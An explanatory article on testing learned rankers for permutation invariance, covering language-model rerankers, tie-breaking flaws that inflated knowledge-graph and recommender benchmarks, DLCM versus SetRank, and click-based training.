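# Permutation invariance as a test for learned candidate rankers

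## What a candidate ranker is and what reordering tests

A candidate ranker takes a query and a collection of candidates and orders the candidates from best to worst. The candidates may be documents in a search engine, products in a shop, possible answers to a question, or job applicants. In most learned rankers, a scorer, which is a function learned from data, gives each candidate a number, and the program then sorts the candidates by that number. If the candidates form a set, the order in which they enter the scorer should not affect the ranking. Shuffling the candidates and scoring them again tests this, even when the right ranking is unknown.

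For the query "jaguar", the scorer might receive four web pages: A, an encyclopedia article on the animal; B, a zoo's page on the same animal; C, the car maker's home page; and D, a football team's page. If it gives them scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, sorting yields the ranking ABCD. If the pages are instead entered in the order C, A, D, B, each page should keep its score, so the scorer should return 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, and sorting should yield ABCD again.

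### One candidate at a time, or several together

A pointwise scorer receives one candidate at a time, so B gets 0.8 whether or not A is in the collection. A listwise scorer receives several candidates together, so B's score can depend on its companions, the other candidates in the same batch. "Pointwise" and "listwise" also describe the loss function that training minimises, and a model's scorer and loss can be of different types. In 2014, Pareek and Ravikumar pointed out in *A Representation Theory for Ranking Functions* that gradient-boosted decision trees remain pointwise scorers even when trained with a listwise loss, because the finished model is a sum of functions of single candidates.

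One reason to score candidates together is that people compare them. *SetRank* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which search users weigh several results against each other before they click, and others in which annotators judge a document differently depending on what else is in the list. Another reason is redundancy, which Pareek and Ravikumar illustrate with the query "jaguar". A good result list covers the car, the animal and the sports team, but a pointwise scorer cannot rank page B lower when page A already covers the animal.

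Pointwise scoring with a language model also takes extra computation, because each candidate needs its own pass and each pass repeats the instruction and the query. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) reports 45% lower latency per query with 20 candidates in one prompt than with one candidate per prompt. The shared prompt improved quality when the task was to find the passages that jointly answer a question, but made no distinguishable difference when the task was to judge the relevance of single passages.

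A ranker that scores candidates together can give different results when their order changes. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025), a comparison of language-model rerankers, rates sensitivity to input order as low for pointwise methods, intermediate for methods that compare two candidates at a time, and high for listwise methods.

### Equivariant scores and invariant rankings

Fix the query and write x = (x₁, …, xₘ) for the candidates in the order in which they enter. The scorer f returns one number per slot, f(x) = (f₁(x), …, fₘ(x)). Let π be a permutation, that is, a rearrangement of the m slots. The scorer is permutation equivariant if

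f(π(x)) = π(f(x)) for every π.

In words: rearranging the input rearranges the scores in the same way, so each candidate keeps its own score. Pareek and Ravikumar call this property exchangeability. Permutation invariance is a property of the final ranking. Write R(x) for the list of candidates, by identity, after sorting. The ranking is invariant if

R(π(x)) = R(x) for every π.

If a scorer is equivariant and no two scores tie, the ranking is invariant. An equivariant scorer gives each candidate the same score whatever the input order, and distinct scores have only one descending order, so sorting always returns the same list. If B and C both score 0.6, the sort must break the tie by another rule, and a common one puts whichever came first in the input ahead. Swapping B and C in the input then changes the ranking, even though their scores stay the same.

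Reordering the candidates can change their scores without changing their ranking. For example, a scorer might add 0.1 to every score whenever page A comes first in the input. The ranking would stay the same, but a program that keeps only candidates above a fixed cutoff might keep different ones. Some language-model rerankers generate an ordered list without scores, so only their ranking can be tested.

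Every pointwise scorer is equivariant. Its score has the form fᵢ(x) = g(xᵢ), with the same function g in every slot. A candidate moved from slot 1 to slot 3 keeps its score, because the formula doesn't include the slot or the other candidates. This design guarantees that a pointwise scorer passes any reordering test, barring ties or random noise in the computation, so we learn nothing new about the scorer when it passes.

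For listwise scorers Pareek and Ravikumar proved what equivariance permits. Every equivariant scorer has the form

fᵢ(x) = h(xᵢ, {xⱼ : j ≠ i}),

where h is a single function and the curly brackets mean that the companions enter as an unordered collection. The proof takes two steps. Swap two companions of candidate i: equivariance says that they exchange scores and that nothing else happens, so the score of i cannot depend on how its companions are arranged. Then swap candidate i with the candidate in slot 1: the two exchange scores, so the function for slot i must be the function for slot 1 with the arguments exchanged, and one h serves for all slots. A pointwise scorer is the special case in which h ignores the collection.

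They also show that h breaks down further into a sum of products. Each product has one factor per companion, and each factor depends only on the candidate and that companion. Factors can be multiplied in any order, so the order of the companions doesn't affect the result. The decomposition is proved in full when the features take finitely many values. For continuous features, it is proved for lists of three candidates, and for longer lists only under extra assumptions.

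A ranker for the jaguar pages could start from the scores above and subtract 0.6 from a page if any companion with a higher starting score covers the same meaning. B drops to 0.2 and the other scores stay the same. Because this rule treats the companions as an unordered collection, the ranking is ACDB for every input order. If the rule instead subtracted 0.6 when any *earlier* page in the input covered the same meaning, the input ABCD would still give ACDB. But with the input BACD, A would be penalised and fall to 0.3, and the ranking would become BCDA. Swapping two pages in the input would move the best page from first place to last. A permutation violation is any change in a candidate's score or rank when only the input order has changed.

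### How order enters a language model

The faulty rule exaggerates a real property of language models. Most current models have a decoder-only design, which processes text from left to right as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Attention lets the model's internal representation of one token take in information from other tokens, and these models use causal attention, which limits this to earlier tokens. When a prompt lists four candidates, the model computes its representation of the first without information about the other three, and its representation of the fourth with information about all four.

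Positional encoding is the second way that order can affect a candidate's score. Attention without the causal restriction ignores token order, which matters in most language, so designers add a signal that marks each token's position. In the common rotary version (RoPE), the attention between two tokens depends on the distance between them. A candidate in slot 20 is much further from the query than one in slot 1, and its score can differ for that reason alone.

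Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, write the resulting score in a recommender as

sᵢ = f(H, cᵢ, c₁…cᵢ₋₁, pᵢ),

where H is the user's history, cᵢ the candidate, c₁…cᵢ₋₁ the candidates before it and pᵢ its position. Set beside the general form of an equivariant scorer, the formula has two things wrong with it: only some of the companions enter, and there is a position term. That does not prove that scores will move by any noticeable amount, since training might have made the model nearly indifferent to both. It does mean that nothing in the architecture prevents it, and that someone has to measure. The problem is also older than language models. Jurewicz and Derczynski (2021), in *Set-to-Sequence Methods in Machine Learning*, note that recurrent networks, which process their input one element after another, are sensitive to its order, and that ordinary feed-forward networks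 fail the requirement too.

### When order should not matter, and when it may

The elements of a set have no order, so {x, y, z} and {z, y, x} are the same set. A ranker that returns different results for the two is, as Jurewicz and Derczynski put it, treating its input as a sequence. Bito and colleagues doubt that such a ranker is a well-defined function of the candidate set. Pang and colleagues note that the input order usually has some source, such as document numbers or creation dates, and that a scorer that depends on order can learn to use these incidental details as evidence of relevance.

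The argument holds only if the candidates' order carries no information the ranker should use. Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) note in *Ranked by Position* that order may matter where the designers intend it as an input feature. In their recommender, the prompt lists the user's past interactions in chronological order, followed by the candidates. They shuffle only the candidates. A test that also shuffled the history would count legitimate use of its order as a fault.

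Search is the harder case because a reranker there usually receives its candidates already ranked by a system that uses less compute, and this first-stage order is a rough estimate of relevance. *ResRank* (2026) tests a language-model reranker with the candidates in first-stage order, in reverse and in random order. Reversing the list lowered average performance on BEIR, a suite of search benchmarks, by more than six points, and random order scored between the other two. The paper argues that this weakness matters less in practice because first-stage lists already arrive roughly sorted by relevance. That is a fair point, but it also means that some of the reranker's measured quality may come from the earlier system. Designers who want the reranker to use the first-stage rank can attach it to each candidate as a feature. The rank then stays with the candidate when the list is shuffled, so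 the test applies without exception.

### Running the test

The procedure is short:

1. Fix the query, the candidates and every other part of the input.
2. Put the candidates in a random order and score them.
3. Match each score to the identity of its candidate.
4. Repeat with other orders, and compare the scores and the rankings.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong by comparing scores slot by slot instead of page by page. In the jaguar example, the input C, A, D, B returns 0.6, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8. Every page has kept its score, even though the number in every slot differs from the original 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4.

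A program can try all 24 orders of four candidates, but twenty candidates have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so in practice the tester samples M permutations and obtains M rankings, R₁ to R_M. Frohmann and colleagues use ten, which gives 45 pairs of rankings to compare. A sample can show that a scorer depends on order, but it cannot rule this out, because an untested order might still change the ranking. The worst case may also be much larger than the typical variation seen across random orders.

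Two other causes can look like an effect of order. First, large models do not always return the same numbers for the same input. When Frohmann and colleagues sent identical permutations to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a second time, 96.3% of the grades agreed, in a check of only three queries. The tester therefore needs to repeat some runs without shuffling, as a baseline. Second, a long list may be split across prompts, such as 100 candidates in five prompts of 20. Shuffling the whole list before the split changes which candidates appear together as well as their positions. Shuffling only within each prompt keeps the groups fixed.

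The procedure uses no relevance labels (human judgements of which candidates are good), so it can run on live queries that nobody has judged, and it needs only a few extra passes through the scorer. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when the correct output is unknown or impractical to obtain, the tester checks a relation that must hold between several runs. For example, a program for the sine function should return the same value for x and π − x (π here is the number), and a tester can check this without knowing any sine values. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) traces the use of reordered input data as such a relation to a 2008 paper. Without labels, however, the test cannot show whether a ranking is good, and a scorer that ranked pages by the length of their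 titles would pass.

### Labels and positions

Prompts usually label the candidates with letters or numbers, and a model may favour a label as well as a position. In *PageRecall* (2026), a paper on answering questions from scientific literature, the system answered 50 multiple-choice questions and chose A eight times, B eight times, C twelve times and D twenty-two times. D was also the last option in every list, so a single ordering cannot separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the final position. *PageRecall* responded by moving the option texts between the slots, keeping the letters in place, and taking a majority vote over three arrangements. Accuracy on the development questions rose from 0.854 to 0.902, but this gain came from only two changed answers. Because D stayed last in every arrangement, the method also cannot show whether the letter or the position caused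 the preference.

The tester can isolate the effect of position by moving each label with its item, so that page A remains "A" wherever it appears, or isolate the effect of the label by renaming the items without moving them. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) tried to separate the two effects and found that removing the option letters notably reduced the models' bias, while shuffling the letters changed it little. The paper considered the letters a main cause of the bias and found that the effect of position was irregular across models and tasks. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) disputed how much shuffling could establish, since its effect varied widely between models. When it replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no inherent order, the models still favoured some symbols over others.

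Rerankers are also sensitive to labels. In the prompts of Frohmann and colleagues, the numbers [1] to [20] belong to the slots, so a shuffled document changes its number as well as its place. When a separate experiment renamed the markers without changing the order, the untrained model's scores changed. Training the model to give consistent scores across orders did not remove this sensitivity. If labels change along with positions, a tester can still report that the presentation affects the scores, but cannot attribute the effect to position in particular.

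### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of the same candidates agree. It is the share of candidate pairs that the two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently. For example, ABCD and BACD order five of the six pairs alike and differ only on AB, so tau is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and reversed rankings have a tau of −1. The two outputs of the faulty jaguar rule, ACDB and BCDA, agree only on CD, so their tau is 1/6 − 5/6 = −0.67.

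Tau counts a swap at the top of the list the same as one at the bottom, although users mostly look at the top. A single swap also changes tau less in a longer list. With 25 candidates there are 300 pairs, so exchanging two neighbours lowers tau only from 1 to 0.993.

Tau compares two rankings without measuring the quality of either. Most of the literature on search measures quality with nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places), which requires relevance labels. Each of the first ten candidates contributes its relevance grade times a weight that falls with rank: 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.5 in third and 0.29 in tenth. Dividing the sum by the largest sum that any ordering could reach gives a value between 0 and 1. If pages A and B have the same relevance grade, ABCD and BACD have the same nDCG@10, although the tau between them is 0.67. A scorer's nDCG@10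 can therefore stay steady across shuffles while the candidates at the top change places.

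## Tied scores in knowledge graph completion

A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). Real graphs lack many true facts, and knowledge graph completion is the task of filling them in. Given (Marie Curie, born in, ?), a model scores every entity in the graph as a possible tail, and a program sorts the entities by score. To evaluate a model, researchers hide a known fact and record the rank of the entity that completes it. Before computing the rank, they remove any other correct entities, so that ranking a different true answer higher doesn't lower the model's result. The usual summary is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, averaged over all test questions.

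Knowledge graph completion models that score one triplet at a time are pointwise scorers, so reordering the candidates can change their rankings only if scores tie. Several published models produced many tied scores.

Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) began *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* with an inconsistency in published results. On FB15k-237, a benchmark of general facts, the reported MRRs of the neural networks ConvKB and CapsE were 21.8% and 60.9% higher, respectively, than that of ConvE, an earlier network. On WN18RR, a benchmark of relations between words, they were 42.3% and 3.4% lower. Two simpler models, RotatE and TuckER, had improved on ConvE on both benchmarks.

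Sun and colleagues found a test fact in FB15k-237 for which 8,520 of 14,541 wrong candidates had exactly the same score as the right one. Over the whole test set, an average of 125 entities tied with the right answer under ConvKB and 197 under CapsE, compared with 0.002 under ConvE.

They traced the ties to the ReLU activation, a common component of neural networks that replaces every negative number with zero. For the correct triplets, ReLU set 87.3% of the neurons in ConvKB and 92.2% in CapsE to zero, compared with about 41.1% in ConvE. A neuron at zero carries no information about the candidate entity. With so many neurons at zero, the representations of different triplets became almost identical, and many triplets received the same score.

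### Where the right answer goes in the list

When the right answer ties with other candidates, its rank depends on how the evaluation code breaks the tie. The code for ConvKB and CapsE put the right answer at the start of the candidate list. With a stable sort, which keeps tied candidates in their input order, the right answer ranked ahead of every candidate it tied with.

Suppose that one right answer ties with 99 wrong ones and that nothing scores higher. If it enters first, it ranks 1st and its reciprocal rank is 1. If it enters last, it ranks 100th and its reciprocal rank is 0.01. If its place is random, each rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely, and the average reciprocal rank is

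(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) / 100 ≈ 0.052.

A model that gives every triplet the same score does not distinguish the right answer from the other candidates, but it would get a perfect mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 1 if the right answer were always listed first. With 14,541 candidates in random order, its MRR would be about 0.0007.

Sun and colleagues re-ran the models with the right answer at the top of the list, at the bottom, and in a random place. These are the MRRs on FB15k-237:

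| Model | Published | Top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |
| KBAT | 0.518 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

CapsE beats RotatE by a wide margin with top placement but has less than half of RotatE's MRR with random placement. Moving the right answer from a random place to the top improved its mean rank by 99 places for CapsE and 63 for ConvKB. As expected, these gains are about half the number of entities that tied with it, which was 197 for CapsE and 125 for ConvKB. On WN18RR, top placement raised ConvKB's MRR by only 0.002 over random placement and didn't raise CapsE's at all, which largely explains why their large gains appeared on only one benchmark.

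KBAT's MRR also collapsed, but it is identical under all three placements, so ties cannot be the reason. Sun and colleagues found that the original code had leaked test facts into the model's training, and the MRR was 0.157 after they fixed the leak.

### Unchanged scores and a changed ranking

Shuffling the candidates for ConvKB would leave every entity's score unchanged but change the ranking, as with the two tied jaguar pages. In the example with 8,520 ties, the right answer could land in any of 8,521 consecutive places. A tester can confirm that ties are the cause by counting equal scores, without knowing the right answer.

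The results were inflated only because the scorer gave many candidates the same score and the evaluation always broke those ties in favour of the correct answer. RotatE produces almost no ties, so the correct answer's position in the list made no difference. For CapsE, the fixed position hid the ties, because the correct answer was listed first in every run and nobody saw its rank change. Shuffling the list even once per question would have exposed the problem.

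### Ties from rounding

Ties can also appear when a network distinguishes the candidates but the last step of the computation rounds the difference away. Many scorers end with a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. It preserves the order of the scores in exact arithmetic, but in the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, raw scores of 20 and 30 both come out as exactly 1.

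Ma and Cheng (2026), in *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?*, found this fault in models that recommend an item to a group, such as a film for friends to watch together. Several codebases applied an extra sigmoid to each item's score during training, and the evaluation code listed the right item first. On the film dataset CAMRa2011, the original evaluation of the DHMAE model ranked the right item first in 97.8% of test cases. Averaged over all orderings of the tied items, the figure was 0.02%. On average, about three quarters of the candidates shared the top score.

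The same correction lowered a second model, DGGVAE, from 93.2% to 6.1%. When Ma and Cheng retrained it without the extra sigmoid, it reached 22.7%, about the same as CubeRec, an older method that never used one and scored 22.5%. Most of the apparent progress on this dataset therefore came from ties. DHMAE stayed at 0.02% even after retraining, so removing a source of ties is not always enough to make a model distinguish the candidates. On a second dataset, one model became clearly worse without the extra sigmoid, perhaps because smaller score differences had made training more stable.

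Search rerankers run into the same problem when engineers save computation by storing numbers with fewer digits. The 16-bit format BF16 has only 128 distinct values between 0.5 and 1, so documents with slightly different scores often end up tied. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, tested a small reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, on queries with 100 candidate passages each. In BF16, with tied passages kept in input order, its nDCG@10 was 0.750, higher than both its 0.735 in full precision and the 0.745 of a competing model, gte. Averaged over all orders of the tied passages, it was 0.684, well below gte's 0.742. Input order probably inflated the score because the dataset tends to list relevant passages early, though not by design.

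These ties were easy to remove. Yang and colleagues kept the network in BF16 and computed only the final scoring step in 32 bits. This reduced the gap between the best and worst nDCG@10 that tie-breaking could produce from 0.256 to 0.011. The same fix would not help ConvKB, because its network loses the differences between candidates before the final step.

### Four grades for a hundred passages

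Language models reintroduce ties in another form because prompts often ask them for whole-number grades. Frohmann and colleagues, whose study of rerankers with equal ranking quality appears later, had GPT-5.4 grade 100 passages per query on a scale from 0 to 3. With only four grades, 24% of all pairs would tie even if the model gave each grade to exactly 25 passages. In practice, nearly half of the pairs tied.

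Breaking ties by input order instead of document identifier raised GPT-5.4's nDCG@10 considerably, from 0.468 to 0.511. The passages came in the order of a first-stage keyword search, so the higher score probably reflects some of that search's ranking as well as the reranker's.

The tie rule also changed how stable the model appeared. In one experiment, a second language model answered questions from the five passages that GPT-5.4 scored highest, and Frohmann and colleagues measured how often the answer differed between two input orders. This flip rate was 0.094 with an order-independent tie rule and 0.200 with a stable sort. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 graded several responses to a prompt, and the top- and bottom-ranked responses became a "chosen" and "rejected" pair, of the kind developers use to train other models. The pair changed between orders at a rate of 0.489 with the order-independent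 rule and 0.851 with a stable sort. Replacing the stable sort with the order-independent rule, while keeping the same grades, therefore removed more than half of the answer flips and over two fifths of the pair flips.

A finer score avoids most ties when a model's internal probabilities are accessible. For their own rerankers, Frohmann and colleagues used the average grade, weighted by each grade's probability. A passage with an even chance of 2 or 3 then scores 2.5 instead of tying with every other 2 or 3. Within a query, 99.6% of these scores were distinct. Ranking also improved. An untrained Qwen3-4B model had an nDCG@10 of 0.369 with the average grade, against 0.337 with the single most probable grade.

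### Which tie rules are sound

A deployed system has to return one list. It can make that list independent of input order by breaking ties with a property of each candidate, such as a document identifier or a stored first-stage rank. Breaking ties at random is fair to the candidates, but the list can then differ each time the system runs.

Breaking ties by identifier makes the reordering test easier to pass, though. A scorer that gave every candidate the same grade would return the same list for every input order, sorted by identifier, and Kendall's tau between any two runs would be 1. For this reason, Frohmann and colleagues left GPT-5.4 out of their main comparison of ranking stability. It would have come second among the rerankers with ties broken by identifier, but about sixth with tied pairs discounted. A stability figure for a scorer with many ties means little unless the share of tied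 pairs is reported with it.

Evaluation has a different aim, which is to keep the order of tied candidates from raising or lowering a scorer's results. Ties raise the results under top placement and lower them under bottom placement. Sun and colleagues recommended random placement, arguing that someone faced with several equally scored candidates can only pick one at random. Their results barely changed across five random seeds.

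In *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020) objected that random ranks are not always reproducible, and proposed using the midpoint between the best and worst possible rank. In the example with 99 ties, the midpoint is 50.5, which is also the average rank under random placement. But the midpoint rule gives an MRR of 0.020, the reciprocal of 50.5, while random placement gives 0.052 on average. The midpoint rule also always counts the answer as outside the top ten, although random placement puts it in the top ten one time in ten.

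Averaging the metric itself over all orders of the tied candidates avoids both problems. Ma and Cheng give an exact formula for the chance that the right answer lands in the first K places. If a candidates score strictly higher than the right answer and b candidates share its score, counting the right answer itself, its possible ranks run from a + 1 to a + b, and the chance is

max(0, min(K, a + b) − a) / b.

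With a = 0, b = 100 and K = 10, this is 0.1, and calculating it requires no random numbers. Yang and colleagues also report the highest and lowest values that the ties allow, to show how much of a result depends on the ties.

Breaking ties by input order is sound in an evaluation only if that order is unrelated to which answer is right. According to the survey *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020), this rule should match random placement overall, but in the code for ConvKB, CapsE and the group recommenders, the right answer had a special place in the list. Berrendorf and colleagues found that practice varied widely at the time. Of the implementations they list, 14 took whatever rank the sorting routine returned, eight used the best possible rank, two the worst and three the midpoint between them.

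Some later work on knowledge graphs adopted the correction. *MLMLM* (2020), which completes facts with a language model, used random placement throughout and compared its results only with those from similar protocols. *SAFRAN* (2021), a rule-based method, warned that results with top placement are not comparable with those from random or average ranks. Neighbouring fields did not reliably adopt the practice. In 2025 Yang and colleagues found that MTEB, a widely used benchmark suite for text retrieval, still had no principled way of handling ties and cut off its ranked lists with tied items in an arbitrary order.

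## Search rerankers that read an earlier ranking: DLCM and SetRank

In knowledge graph completion, reordering the candidates left every score unchanged and affected only how the program broke ties. When a scorer reads its candidates together, reordering them can change the scores. An early example in search is the Deep Listwise Context Model (DLCM), whose designers deliberately made its scores depend on the input order.

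Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Deep Listwise Context Model for Ranking Refinement*, began from the fact that what makes a page relevant depends on the query. Someone searching for "political news" needs recent pages. Someone looking for the first season of *Friends* to watch online needs pages that match the words of the query, and their age matters less. The top results of a first search give some indication of which features matter for the query, so DLCM reads them before it scores any results.

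### How DLCM reads the list

DLCM reranks in three steps:

1. A conventional ranker orders the documents and passes on the top results, typically 40. The strongest ranker that Ai and colleagues used here was LambdaMART, a pointwise scorer built from gradient-boosted decision trees.
2. A recurrent network reads these documents one at a time, from the lowest ranked to the highest, and updates a state vector after each one.
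3. A scoring function combines the network's output for each document with the final state, and the program sorts by the result.

The network receives each document as a list of numerical features, such as a keyword-matching score or a click rate, without the text.

The reading direction matters because each update partly overwrites the state. Suppose every update keeps half of the old state and takes half from the new document. If the first-stage ranking of the jaguar pages is ABCD, the network reads D, C, B and then A, so A makes up 1/2 of the final state, B 1/4, C 1/8 and D 1/16. If the list arrives in reverse, D makes up 1/2 and A only 1/16. In the real network the proportions vary by document, but the documents read last still tend to have the most influence.

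Ai and colleagues wanted the highest-ranked documents to have this influence because they regarded first-stage positions as strong indicators of relevance. When the network read the list from top to bottom instead, it performed significantly worse. Reading in both directions did not improve performance.

On MSLR30K, a Microsoft benchmark of about 31,500 queries, DLCM's performance depended on the first-stage ranker. Its nDCG@10 was 0.422 with lists from SVMrank, the weaker ranker, and 0.469 with lists from LambdaMART. A network that scored the same documents one at a time, and so could not use their order, reached 0.415 with the SVMrank lists and 0.416 with the LambdaMART lists. The two rankers do not pass on exactly the same documents, but that hardly affected the pointwise network, so most of DLCM's gain of 0.047 probably came from the better order.

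LambdaMART alone had an nDCG@10 of 0.464, so DLCM improved on it by only 0.005. When Ai and colleagues trained DLCM with a different loss function, ListMLE, it matched LambdaMART to three decimals on all eight metrics they reported, which suggests that it had learned to return the list almost unchanged. A scorer that copies its input order fails the reordering test as badly as possible, but its rankings are still good if the first stage's are.

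### Attention without positions

Pang and colleagues considered this dependence a weakness because any fault in the first-stage ranking would carry over to the final one. Their SetRank replaces the recurrent network with the self-attention used in language models, but applies it to documents instead of tokens and omits the causal mask and positional encoding.

Let xᵢ be the feature vector of document i. Leaving aside a scaling factor and some learned weights that are the same for every document, self-attention replaces xᵢ with a weighted average of all the documents:

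yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(xᵢ · xₖ).

The weight wᵢⱼ depends on how similar documents i and j are, not on their slot numbers. Shuffling the documents reorders the terms of the two sums without changing their totals, so each document keeps its own yᵢ and the operation is equivariant. The other layers apply the same weights to each document separately, so they are equivariant too, and stacking equivariant layers gives an equivariant network. SetRank stacks six such blocks and turns each document's last vector into a score.

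A second version, SetRank-IMSAB, first condenses the documents into 20 summary vectors. Each document then attends to these vectors instead of to every other document. The vectors are sums over all documents, so they do not depend on their order either.

An equivariant scorer can still perform worse when its input changes in ways other than order. Pang and colleagues trained models on 40 documents per query and tested them with 240. On Istella, a benchmark from an Italian search engine, nDCG@10 fell by 0.016 for the basic SetRank, 0.005 for SetRank-IMSAB, and 0.033 for DLCM without a first-stage order. A reordering test would not reveal SetRank's loss, because the loss comes from the number of documents rather than their order.

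### Attaching the first-stage rank to each document

Although SetRank ignores input order, it can still use the first-stage ranking. In an optional variant, Pang and colleagues turn each document's first-stage rank into a learned vector, which they call an ordinal embedding, and add it to the document's features:

xᵢ = dᵢ + p(rankᵢ).

A shuffle moves each rank together with its document, and the attention formula is the same as before, so the proof of equivariance still applies.

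A document can also have several ranks, whose vectors are added together. With ranks from LambdaMART alone, SetRank-IMSAB had an nDCG@10 of 0.683 on Istella. Adding the ranks from three weaker rankers raised it only to 0.686. A recurrent network like DLCM's can't combine rankings this way if it takes the ranking from the order of its input, because a list has only one order.

### When the first-stage order is evidence

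Pang and colleagues compared the models with and without the first-stage ranking. All of them reranked the top 40 documents from LambdaMART. These are the nDCG@10 values on Istella and MSLR30K:

| Model | First-stage ranking available | Istella | MSLR30K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMART | (is the first stage) | 0.6591 | 0.4640 |
| DLCM | no | 0.6310 | 0.4245 |
| SetRank-IMSAB | no | 0.6737 | 0.4428 |
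| DLCM | yes, as input order | 0.6680 | 0.4690 |
| SetRank-IMSAB | yes, as a feature | 0.6834 | 0.4696 |

On Istella, a version of SetRank that did not receive LambdaMART's ranking as input outperformed both LambdaMART and DLCM, even though DLCM did receive that ranking. On MSLR30K, the same version of SetRank reranked LambdaMART's top 40 documents and scored 0.021 lower than LambdaMART's original order. DLCM, which fails the reordering test, scored 0.026 higher than this version of SetRank.

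A scorer that fails the permutation test may therefore be using real evidence. On MSLR30K, a designer who chose between DLCM and the order-blind SetRank by this test alone would have picked the worse ranker. The test can show that a scorer's results depend on the input order, but not whether that order is arbitrary, such as one set by document numbers, or comes from a good earlier system.

LambdaMART's ranking helped the networks even though LambdaMART computed it from the same features they received. The ranking gave them the result of a computation that they had not learned to reproduce, perhaps partly because they trained only on the top documents while LambdaMART trained on all of them.

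Pasumarthi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Attentive Document Interaction Networks for Permutation Equivariant Ranking*, took the opposite view of the first-stage order. They worked on a similar attention network and argued that a scorer should be equivariant so that errors in gathering the candidates do not bias the final ranking. They distinguished reranking an ordered list from ranking a set, and classed recurrent models like DLCM as rerankers. Which view is right depends on whether the earlier ranking contains information that the reranker lacks. It did on MSLR30K, but on Istella it added only 0.010 to SetRank's result.

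Comparisons with LambdaMART from this period need some caution. Qin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Are Neural Rankers Still Outperformed by Gradient Boosted Decision Trees?*, found that most recent neural rankers performed well below the best publicly available boosted trees on benchmark datasets, a gap the field had largely overlooked. *Which Tricks Are Important for Learning to Rank?* (2022) notes that the best results in that comparison came from LightGBM's version of LambdaMART. Pang and colleagues used RankLib's version, so SetRank's lead on Istella might have been smaller or absent against LightGBM's. A stronger LambdaMART would also give a reranker a more useful first-stage ranking.

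### Shuffling the input and corrupting the rank

Pang and colleagues also tested the effect of mistakes in the first-stage ranking. They trained DLCM and SetRank-IMSAB on clean LambdaMART lists from Istella, then reversed a gradually increasing number of randomly chosen document pairs in the test lists. DLCM's nDCG@10 fell sharply. SetRank's fell much less with rank embeddings and did not change without them.

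The experiment's effect on the input differed among the three models. Reversing a pair changed the order in which DLCM read the documents. In SetRank with rank embeddings, it changed the ranks attached to the documents, which are part of their content, so that model's decline is not a permutation violation.

Suppose that the first-stage ranking of the jaguar pages is ABCD, so that the input is (A, 1), (B, 2), (C, 3), (D, 4). A tester can change it in two ways:

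- **Shuffling the input** might give (C, 3), (A, 1), (D, 4), (B, 2). Every page keeps its rank, and an equivariant scorer must return the same score for each page.
- **Corrupting the rank** might give (A, 4), (B, 2), (C, 3), (D, 1). The scorer now receives false information about A and D, and if it uses first-stage ranks at all, their scores should change.

Shuffling the candidates tests whether the scorer is equivariant. A scorer can pass this test and still rely almost entirely on the first-stage ranking. Corrupting the ranks measures that reliance, which matters because a faulty update to the first-stage system would have a similar effect.

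The code must store each document's first-stage rank before the shuffle. If it numbers the documents as they enter the network, each number depends on the document's input position, and the scorer is no longer equivariant. When lists always arrive in first-stage order, the two versions give identical results, so ordinary evaluation would not reveal the mistake.

*Context-Aware Learning to Rank with Self-Attention* (2020) sorted the MSLR30K documents by the scores of a first-stage model and gave a self-attention ranker a positional encoding of each document's slot in that order. The encoding improved nDCG@5 (the same measure over the first five places) by 0.003 to 0.017 under all seven loss functions tested. This again suggests that the first-stage order is useful, but the gain disappears if the order is disturbed before the documents reach the ranker. Attaching the same information to the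 documents themselves would avoid that risk.

The paper split the training data into five parts and produced the first-stage scores for each part with a model trained on the other four. A model ranks its own training data unrealistically well, so a reranker trained on such rankings would learn to rely too heavily on the first stage.

### Learning from clicks

Human annotators assigned the relevance grades in MSLR30K and Istella without basing them on the first-stage order. Search companies also train rankers on clicks, which are far cheaper to collect. But clicks depend on the order in which users saw the results, and this changes what a scorer may safely learn from that order.

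Yang, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Multivariate Scoring Functions for Automatic Unbiased Learning to Rank*, use a standard model of clicking. A user clicks a result if they notice it and find it relevant, and the two events are independent:

P(click) = P(noticed) × P(relevant).

Suppose that users notice the first result 90% of the time and the fifth 30% of the time. A page with a 0.5 chance of being relevant gets clicks 45% of the time in first place. A better page, with a 0.8 chance, gets clicks 24% of the time in fifth place. A ranker trained directly on these clicks would learn to prefer the worse page. The usual remedy is to count each click in fifth place three times, since 0.9/0.3 = 3. The better page then has 0.72 weighted clicks against 0.45, which restores the true ratio of 0.8 to 0.5.

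In practice, nobody knows how often users notice each position in the ranking, so the Dual Learning Algorithm (DLA) trains two models on the same clicks. One estimates how visible each position is, and the other, the ranker, estimates relevance. DLA uses each model's estimates to correct the clicks the other learns from.

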